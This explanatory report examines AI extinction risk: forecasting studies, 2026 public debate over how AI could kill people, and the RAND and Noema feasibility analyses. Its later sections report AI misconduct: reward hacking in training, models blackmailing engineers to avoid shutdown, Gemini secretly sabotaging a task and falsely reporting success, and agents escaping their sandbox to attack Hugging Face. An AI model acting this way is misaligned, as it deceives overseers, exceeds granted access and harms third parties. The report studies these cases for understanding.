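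In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. It tested something close to the idea that skepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity with the arguments, in which case studying them should bring people's views closer together.

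The Institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in the subject. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The Institute chose the two groups because they disagreed strongly, so their averages can't represent AI experts or superforecasters as a whole.

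Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, made forecasts and debated one another online and in video calls. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk.

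Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, which is evidence against a simple misunderstanding. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. An earlier, larger tournament, which according to Hadshar had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, ended in much the same way. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

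The adversarial collaboration also asked how AI might cause human extinction by 2100. The table gives each group's median forecast.

| Cause of extinction | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The concerned group's median estimate for intentional extinction by AI was four times as high as for unintentional extinction and 24 times as high as for misuse. The groups were closest on misuse, where their medians differed by a factor of about 17, compared with 600 for intentional extinction by AI.

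This was a small group of recommended experts, and the question covered only extinction, so we can't conclude that advocates had settled on one pathway since 2020. The project's broader term, "existential catastrophe", included only extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. It excluded outcomes in which most people lived comfortably but permanently lost control of the future. One reader whose estimates were otherwise close to the concerned group's thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome from AI.

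Much of the project was a search for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's minds about the main issue. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5% on average.

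The groups' estimates would remain far apart even then. If evaluators found no such abilities, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%, while the median skeptic's would stay near 0.1%. A positive finding, which the skeptics thought very unlikely, would raise the median skeptic's estimate only to 1%.

The search also revealed differences among the participants who were worried about AI. Some said that a positive finding would make them more worried because dangerous AI would be closer, while others would be less worried because evaluators had caught the problem in time. Five concerned participants thought that a year of more than 15% world economic growth before 2070 would raise the risk of an existential catastrophe, and six thought it would lower the risk. Some forecasters would see such growth as a sign of powerful and dangerous AI, while others would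 see it as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

People can therefore give similar estimates of the risk and still draw opposite conclusions from the same event. But everyone in the concerned group would become less worried if researchers solved alignment or if governments adopted a particular set of AI policies.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed mainly about how long it would take AI to far surpass people, how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for it, and how well society would respond. Similarly, Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists on the podcast differed mainly over forecasts and causes.

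The two groups also started from different views of history. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group thought about the many large mammals that went extinct after humans arrived on most continents.

The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one bad outcome in the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. These outcomes included a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the centuries. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045,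 and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports that a September 2025 follow-up to the larger tournament found both sides had badly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had reportedly given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve. If this is right, it is a reason to doubt the skeptics' slow timetable, but forecasts of benchmark scores can't show how AI would cause harm.

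## How people would die, in public statements of 2026 and in feasibility studies

People can estimate the chance of human extinction without explaining how anyone would die. In September 2026, after one researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning and another supported him with an estimate of that chance, reporters began asking how people would die.

### A warning without a cause of death

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text (The Washington Times, 2026). He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone this decade. His post drew more than 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

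Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes Coxon's prediction of superhuman systems that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources". The prediction describes how AI might gain power, but not how it would then kill people.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. In a post quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’*, he added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Malwarebytes' *Will AI kill us all within the next decade?* (2026), he was worried about superintelligence that arises from AI improving itself, which does not explain how people would die.

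Coxon partly accepted the complaint. He wrote that he needed to work on explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, but he found specific scenarios very hard to convey (Gulf News, *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*). In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) thought Coxon had left unanswered the more important question of what anyone should do about the danger.

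### Disease, robots and nuclear weapons

In a CNN report that Scripps News carried on September 17, T.M. Brown asked how software could kill 8.3 billion people. Nate Soares and Thomas Larsen gave the fullest public answers.

Larsen and Soares both mentioned engineered disease. In Larsen's scenario, an AI tricks a person into making it, which he found easy to imagine because people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run. In Soares's scenario, it is made in an automated laboratory.

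Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that a design is only the beginning. He compared the work to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole model collapse. He said that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. He also pointed out that anyone can find designs for chemical weapons online, yet they remain rare because laws, police and controls on supplies work well.

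Xing's point about controls is stronger against an AI that has to obtain its own equipment than against Larsen's scenario, in which the AI deceives someone who already works in a laboratory. His point about difficulty applies to both, though how much it matters depends on how far the AI surpasses human scientists. Larsen and Soares explained who might make a virus but not how it would reach everyone.

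Soares's second example was Elon Musk's plan for large numbers of robots that can build more robots. Soares said that once machines can also build factories and power plants, people might no longer be able to turn the AI off. Brown noted that Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for bringing Optimus robots to market. The delays are evidence about when such machines might exist and give people more time to respond, but they don't show that nobody will ever build them.

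The critics who discussed nuclear weapons largely argued against a scenario that Soares does not rely on. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet and follow much stricter engineering standards than ordinary software. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, said the main danger still comes from the weapons themselves.

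Soares answered that he feared an AI that could start from almost nothing and build its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, not one that takes existing weapons. Khlaaf's facts about nuclear security do not apply to this answer, because Soares does not say what the more advanced technology would be. Xing called such appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and said that lawmakers need a chain of physical evidence. Khlaaf similarly objected that nobody could prove the prediction wrong.

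If more computers would help an AI achieve its goals, and it does not care about people, Soares expects it to change the world until people can no longer live in it. This is his main explanation, and it does not depend on any particular weapon. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that when AI uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". This is close to the third reason that Bensinger and colleagues give for expecting extinction, in which industry overheats and pollutes the planet. In Soares's account, the deaths also come late, after AI has gained control of industry on an enormous scale.

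Other critics questioned why people find these stories convincing. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that the arguments are "sci-fi" and help AI companies recruit certain kinds of people. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Lin offered a kinder explanation, that programmers are thrilled to see a machine come to life and so expect its progress to have no limit.

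These motives might explain why the idea spreads inside AI companies. They are a weaker explanation for Soares and Larsen, who work for nonprofits and want to stop or slow the companies. They also have no bearing on whether an AI could build a virus or a self-sustaining industry.

### Five scenarios and a split verdict

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, described five possible scenarios for the public in an essay that CNA republished as *How would AI kill all humans?* He put them roughly in order from the vaguest to the most precise, which he thinks is also the order from least to most probable.

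1. **We'll never know.** People cannot predict the methods of something smarter than they are, just as a dog cannot imagine nuclear war. Walsh replies that superintelligence may still be some distance away.
2. **Paperclips.** In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns all available matter into them. Walsh replies that intelligence is not power, and that courts, planning rules and protesters would get in the way.
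3. **Bioweapons.** An AI makes and releases a dangerous virus. Walsh replies that viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, and that even the Black Death killed only somewhat more than a third of Europe's people.
4. **Nuclear war.** AI enters the chain of command or gives the military false information. Walsh thinks today's weapons could perhaps kill half of humanity, mostly through famine.
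5. **Other humans.** AI destroys jobs, spreads misinformation, divides politics and replaces human relationships until society breaks.

Walsh uses Stuxnet to make the opposite point from Khlaaf's, since the worm got into facilities with no internet connection. Both are right, because the attackers could get the worm in but needed someone to carry it.

Neither of the scenarios Walsh ranks as most probable requires a misaligned superintelligence, and he estimates that nuclear war would leave about four billion people alive. In his fifth scenario, he describes several familiar social problems in some detail, but doesn't explain how a broken society becomes one that can no longer support human life "at any scale". Critics complain about the same kind of gap in the advocates' stories.

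Walsh's reply about paperclips holds for an AI that needs permission to build factories, but Soares is describing one that no longer needs it. Walsh's distinction between intelligence and power therefore brings the argument back to whether AI could gain that much power.

Will Douglas Heaven, a senior editor at MIT Technology Review, said AI would not kill everyone, according to Halk TV's *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*. He thought it might kill some people, for example in a cyberattack on vital infrastructure, but saw no link between the extinction stories and what the technology can do or where it is going. The Halk TV article is a Turkish version of answers the magazine published after an online event on the subject for its subscribers. The answers also appeared in Japanese as MIT Technology Review's *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？*.

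His colleague Grace Huckins also thought extinction unlikely, but she had noticed that the pessimists' predictions about AI's abilities and alignment had been uncomfortably accurate in recent years. She described two ways AI might kill people: someone could order it to, or it could decide to because people stood in the way of its goal.

The two journalists disagree less about the probability of extinction than about how seriously to take the people who predict it. Business Today summarizes the more skeptical view as the claim that there is no realistic pathway to extinction from AI's present abilities. Many advocates would accept this, but their predictions are about more capable systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report takes a similar view of present systems and loss of control.

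### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the question in more detail in 2025. Vermeer explains their approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

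They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count disasters that left enough survivors to continue the species. They examined three threats that people already regard as dangerous to humanity, including geoengineering (deliberately altering the Earth's climate).

| Threat | Could it kill everyone? | What the AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even if AI launched every existing weapon | A part in decisions to launch, or unauthorized access to the systems that control the weapons |
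| Engineered disease | Plausible but extremely difficult | Ways to produce and spread it, and then to reach communities that isolate themselves |
| Geoengineering | Possible if the heating is deliberate and extreme; ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable | Control of industry on a large scale, and a way to hide this from international monitors |

RAND judged that AI could not currently cause a nuclear launch because the command systems have strict safeguards. Gulf News notes that this could change if governments give AI a part in the decision. In the disease scenario, RAND still expected people to oversee and carry out the attack. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer considered pandemics the greatest of the three threats and did not want to shut down AI research.

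Survivors are the main obstacle. Suppose a disease killed 99.99% of the world's 8.3 billion people:

8,300,000,000 × 0.0001 = 830,000 survivors

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could be enough for the species to recover. An AI trying to kill everyone would therefore have to keep attacking after society collapsed, while keeping itself running without human help.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in any of the three cases: the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to win human help and conceal what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) gives a similar but shorter list and reports that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

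Advocates of the takeover accounts would recognize most of this list. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, hides its plans, recruits human helpers and waits until machines can maintain themselves. The largest difference is that RAND concluded none of its scenarios could happen by accident, while Soares expects people to die without the AI ever aiming to kill them.

RAND's and Soares's conclusions could both be correct, because they concern different events. A disease or a war leaves survivors, so extinction would require someone to kill them deliberately. An industry that kept growing until the planet became uninhabitable would leave no survivors, whatever its purpose. But RAND did not study whether AI could build such an industry, and Soares outlines the scenario without studying whether it is feasible.

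Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that RAND overestimated how hard it would be for an AI to cause extinction, because it imagined an attack on people who are still in charge. It argues that an AI already in control could easily kill the population and would have billions of years to do it. It cites past genocides as evidence that mass killing takes little technology.

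The reply is a fair criticism of using the RAND study against accounts in which AI takes control first. A remote village might escape a pandemic but could hardly hide forever from a hostile world government. But genocides are weaker evidence than the reply suggests, since most left survivors and all depended on many human participants. The argument also assumes that the AI already has control and that people would never regain it.

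### What would have to be true before AI could do without people

In a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, but denied that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species disappeared, including many that were probably more intelligent than plants.

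They argued that one species drives another to extinction in one of three ways, and that none of them currently applies to AI:

- **Competing for resources.** People give AI its energy, chips and networks, so the two are not rivals.
- **Hunting or overconsumption.** AI cannot physically hunt people, although governments could create this danger by giving it control of weapons of mass destruction.
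- **Changing the environment.** How much AI affects the climate depends on how many data centers and power plants people choose to build.

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. Before an AI could run without people, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, chip manufacturing, construction, and the maintenance of power plants and cables. Richards and colleagues expected this to take a long time, because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. They called the major steps "checkpoints" at which people could notice the danger and intervene. They thought that in the meantime a superintelligence would understand that it depended on people and try to preserve humanity.

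The three ways nearly match the three reasons Bensinger and colleagues give for expecting people to die. The two sides therefore largely agree about what extinction would require, but disagree about whether people would let AI get that far.

In the takeover stories, the AIs already depend on people for a time. Both Sable and the AIs in *AI 2027* keep people alive while they need them, so dependence only delays the killing. Richards and colleagues would answer that people can act during the delay. Soares expects people to pass the last safe moment "silently". He might be right if each new automated factory looks like any other, but it is harder to see how the whole world economy could stop needing human workers without anyone noticing. People could also notice and carry on anyway, as the accounts of gradual disempowerment predict.

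The example of the plants shows, as Richards and colleagues intended, that intelligence is not what makes a species deadly. It also helps Soares in one respect, because the plants killed without any hostile purpose, by growing and changing the air.

### Killing everyone and disempowering everyone

An AI that depended on people would have a reason to keep them working, but not to leave them in charge. Evidence against extinction therefore does not necessarily weaken the argument that an AI would take control from people.

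Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes. In *extinction*, every human is dead. In *irreversible collapse*, some people may survive, but humanity can never restore a viable civilization. In *permanent disempowerment*, people may be alive and even prosperous, but they have lost all meaningful influence over the long-term future and have no realistic way to regain it.

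Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to show why nobody would intervene in time, why no group would survive anywhere, and why any survivors could not adapt. Showing that AI could cause a war or a financial crash is not enough. Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, but anyone who predicts that it will be permanent has to show why people could never take back control of the decisions they had handed over.

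If the 830,000 survivors of the imaginary disease rebuilt human society, the disease would have been the worst disaster in history but not an existential catastrophe. If they instead lived on a planet that AI controlled permanently, humanity would have lost its power over its own future, even though the AI had failed to kill everyone.

The advocates discussed so far claim quite different outcomes.

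| Claimed outcome | Who claims it |
|---|---|
| Everyone will probably die | Soares; Yudkowsky; Bensinger and colleagues |
| Everyone could die | Coxon, by the end of the decade; Hubinger, with a chance above 10% within ten years |
| People could gradually hand over control and then die out | Critch, with a chance of 50% |
| Nearly everyone dies, or a small group of people rules | Larsen and colleagues in *AI 2027* |
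| People permanently lose power, and may or may not die | Carlsmith; Kulveit and colleagues |
| AI might take over, but probably would not kill everyone | Greenblatt; Shlegeris |
| People lose the ability to steer society; no deaths predicted | Christiano, in his account of measurable goals |

Some advocates refer to more than one of these outcomes. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee who supported Coxon, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to TechCentral.ie. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* writes that humanity could lose all power and go extinct, quickly or gradually, and suspects this is more likely than not. Larsen's later report, *AI 2040*, includes a hopeful scenario in which countries agree on how to develop AI and people begin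 to settle space. Brown notes that AI still takes over in the end, though the scenario is vague about when.

Published probabilities of "doom" are hard to compare because, as Axios points out, some people mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Axios lists estimates of about 20% from Musk, 10–25% from Amodei and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Amodei's figure is for a "catastrophic outcome", so it does not contradict Hubinger's figure for extinction. Hinton says that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

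A simple calculation shows how much the definition matters. If AI could cause extinction only by taking over first, then

chance of extinction = chance of takeover × chance that everyone dies if AI takes over

Two people who both put the probability of extinction at 10% can differ by a factor of almost four on the probability of an AI takeover. If one thinks a takeover would kill everyone with 95% probability, their estimate implies a takeover probability of about 10.5%. If the other thinks it would kill everyone with 25% probability, theirs implies 40%.

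Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility that an AI would spare people changes little. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare relying on that chance to drinking poison in the hope that a brilliant doctor will find a cure that leaves you paralyzed. They still think people will very probably die if governments don't stop the race. Shlegeris and Greenblatt accept much of the argument about takeover but not the step from takeover to people very probably dying, which no feasibility study has tested.

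Alex Turner, who in the FAR AI interviews had rejected the usual takeover story and expected AI to take over only on a person's instructions, spoke at a conference in New Delhi on October 23. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* reports that he gave a one-in-three chance, depending on what people do next, that AI will kill humanity within ten years without anyone instructing it to. He cited the growing independence of AI agents, the difficulty of knowing whether they behave differently when nobody is watching, and researchers' habit of using one AI to check another. These are reasons to expect a loss of control, but they don't explain how people would die, which Coxon had also left open.

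In November, *Experts Warn AI Apocalypse Risk Is Exceptionally High Within Three Years*, on the aggregator HeadTopics, reported a lecture in which Christiano said AI systems could try to take over the world within three years. The report is a weak source, and even if it is accurate, an attempted takeover would not necessarily succeed or kill everyone.

A more systematic search for complete explanations appeared the same month. According to RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценаріїв катастрофи через ШІ*, researchers on a project called AIxrisks, including Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, screened 3,184 documents and found 58 that described at least one full pathway to extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent dystopia. That is less than 2%, but a broad search will always turn up many documents that were not meant to describe a pathway. The researchers drew 95 scenarios from the 58 documents and warned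 that the number of scenarios in a category does not indicate how likely that category is.

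## What experiments and incidents show about each account

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, so researchers can test only the early steps of an extinction scenario, using AI systems that already exist. They can check whether training produces the wrong goals, whether AI systems take access nobody gave them, and whether many systems act together. Evidence for one of these steps supports every account that includes it, but it is not evidence about how people would die.

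Most of this research concerns *agents*, AI systems that work through long tasks on their own, for instance by writing and running programs. When investigators report that an agent wanted something, they are usually summarizing the reasoning it wrote down. That reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not match what caused the behavior.

### Training that rewards cheating

Specification gaming is the easiest step to document. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program that it could query but not see. It found a way to access the hidden original and copied it. The copy earned a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, although the site had no setting for this. It searched its environment, gave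 itself broader permissions and changed the time.

OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. In one of those runs, the agents also probed their surroundings without authorization more often. These findings support accounts in which training itself strengthens the wrong behavior, such as Cotra's and Cohen and colleagues'. In the social media example, the agent acquired extra power to meet a badly designed target, which connects two steps that advocates usually describe separately.

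The review examined past training, so it can't isolate the faulty rewards as the cause. OpenAI later ran a more controlled comparison, giving models the same hacking test once with the brief, generic instructions it uses for research models and once with the instructions and software from its coding product. In preliminary results, the product setup could cut the models' tendency to break into forbidden systems to less than 1% of its level with the research instructions. Behavior that changes this much with the instructions doesn't look like a fixed drive. But Bensinger and colleagues would not find the result very reassuring, since they expect a misaligned system to behave well until it can win.

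Cheating also appears outside OpenAI's own reports. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) is a machine-made summary of a report by METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The summary reports that cheating was a factor in at least 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks, and that no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in systems in ordinary use. A machine-made summary is a weak source for either claim.

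### Good behavior that does not carry over

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments that placed AI agents in fictional dilemmas. Models from several companies sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to find out why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had done this.

They considered three explanations for the behavior. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, another part of training might have had bad side effects, or the safety training might have had a gap that left the model to fall back on what it had learned from human writing. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas the model was an agent with tools. It seems to have treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic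 story and behaved as AIs do in such stories. It also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
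| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3%, or 1% with nearly three times as much material |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1%, with far less material |

The advice conversations worked even though the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Their quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written account of its intended character, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about that character and on stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

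These results show that good behavior in one setting did not carry over to another. They don't quite show goal misgeneralization, which would require that the model had learned a different goal and pursued it consistently. The evidence about fiction fits Amodei's account better, since he suggested that an AI might learn to rebel from science fiction. But the evidence that fiction caused the blackmail is indirect, because stories about admirable AIs might reduce blackmail even if stories about wicked ones had never caused it.

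Another finding could lend some support to Bensinger and colleagues. Training on close copies of the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior on separate checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Developers can therefore eliminate the misbehavior they measure without fixing the underlying problem. But training on the advice conversations also improved behavior in situations quite unlike those conversations, which is harder to reconcile with the view that present methods cannot shape what an AI cares about.

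### Sabotage and self-preservation

The blackmail experiments are relevant to Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found newer models defying people for other reasons as well.

In one scenario, an agent works for a research team that plans to remove some of an AI model's ability to examine itself. The agent has objected that the model could then no longer say it withdraws its consent. The project leader overrules the objection and restricts what the agent may post. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, reasoned that if it canceled the work openly, the team would probably restart it. It secretly made the procedure do nothing and reported success, then admitted what it had done when the leader asked direct questions.

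Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one run, and none of the other ten models did so secretly. Open interference was much more common. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model secretly commits sabotage. By the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, 11 secret sabotages in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 74%. A model with none in 20 could still have a rate as high as 16%. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce bad behavior and refined this one on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn against using the counts to rank models. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also served as the judge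 that classified the runs.

Gemini may also have suspected a test, since it wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be one. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion alone doesn't explain the behavior.

The sabotage supports one part of the treacherous-turn account, the idea that an AI avoids open conflict because it expects to lose. But Gemini was acting on a moral objection about another model and gained no lasting power. This is closer to Amodei's fear that an AI might carry a moral idea too far than to Bostrom's picture of a system that protects itself to pursue some unrelated goal. Self-preservation may still be a motive in other cases, since Lynch and colleagues also report similar sabotage by an agent facing shutdown.

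### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The test used tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. Most of the agents later involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

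Some of the agents got around these limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

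Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the program that would grade the agents' work. Cotra and Greenblatt are also advocates whose views on AI takeover appear earlier, so one might have expected them to find a drive for power.

Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found the correct answers another way but believed the grader would read their records and reject the answers because of how they had got them. They hoped Hugging Face held information about the grader. But OpenAI's grader did not read the records, so the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the answers.

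The investigators had an AI label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
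| Resetting the system they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI judged that about 60 agents were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. Either motive would be specification gaming, because the agent would be seeking a passing score it had not earned.

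### Whether the agents wanted a score or power

If the agents were after a score, those with impossible tasks should have been the most involved, and they were. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than one of the other 700:

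(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

This evidence is not decisive, because impossible tasks may have led agents to join the message board partly by keeping them running longer. An agent that solves its task stops, so it has less time to find the board, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the longer they worked.

The agents' behavior during the attack is better evidence. One agent that had coordinated hundreds of others sought a connection between Hugging Face's systems and its test. When its helpers found none, it seems to have lost interest. An agent that sought power for its own sake would have had good reason to continue. Fortune (2026) reports a similar impression from Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

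A simple wish for a good score explains other evidence less well. Agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. Many of these agents believed they had already ruined their own chances, so they had little to lose. But one that still had a large budget hesitated until other agents persuaded it. OpenAI thinks the agents had carried over a habit of cooperation from exercises in which it trained models to work together. If so, useful behavior had generalized badly, in addition to any specification gaming.

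The labels are uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, produced them, and Wijk and colleagues had little time to check them. They worried that the model described the agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI agreed the scope of the investigation with them and could remove confidential information, though they say it removed nothing important without a note in the text.

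Even if the labels are right, they don't rule out power-seeking. Specification gaming explains why an agent has the wrong aim, but the agent may still seek power to achieve that aim. Two-thirds of the sampled agents were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, which would help with many tasks. Bostrom's argument predicts this behavior, although the final goal here was only a passing grade. The evidence counts against a drive to gain power for its own sake, but supports the claim that power is useful even for modest goals.

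The attack lacked other parts of the classic takeover story. Agents often planned ways around automatic checks, but Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. The investigators saw no long-term plan to keep control after the test. They found that agents recognized the attack as outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them. This resembles the tiger in Bensinger and colleagues' analogy, which knows what behavior will get it whipped but doesn't care whether you live.

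To help settle the question of motive, researchers could give an agent a guaranteed passing score and plenty of time, and see whether it kept acquiring access. An agent that wanted only the score should stop. According to The Decoder, METR thinks full investigations should examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused its behavior. The first question was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation.

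### Many agents, and warnings that people missed

The attack also bears on Barnett's doubt that AI systems would work together almost perfectly. The agents divided up work, assigned tasks and developed rules for using shared equipment. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack soon joined in. But their cooperation was far from perfect. Some overwrote one another's work or impersonated one another by accident. One asked whether anyone objected to a risky step and waited only about 40 seconds for an answer.

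This supports the accounts that involve many systems, though about 95% of these agents were copies of one model. Copies with the same training may react alike to the same opportunity, which helps explain how Christiano's influence-seekers might all fail at once. The agents' behavior is weaker evidence that AIs from rival companies would cooperate, as they do at the end of *AI 2027*.

Collier hopes that experience with weaker systems will prepare people for more dangerous ones. OpenAI's timeline gives her view mixed support. On June 26, agents in the same kind of test took control of an internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the alarm to the test but decided to let the test continue. On July 5, after the service had stopped working, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken it over. It then closed the gaps it had found and restarted its hacking tests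 on July 7. The new agents were communicating by the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19, several days after the attack had ended.

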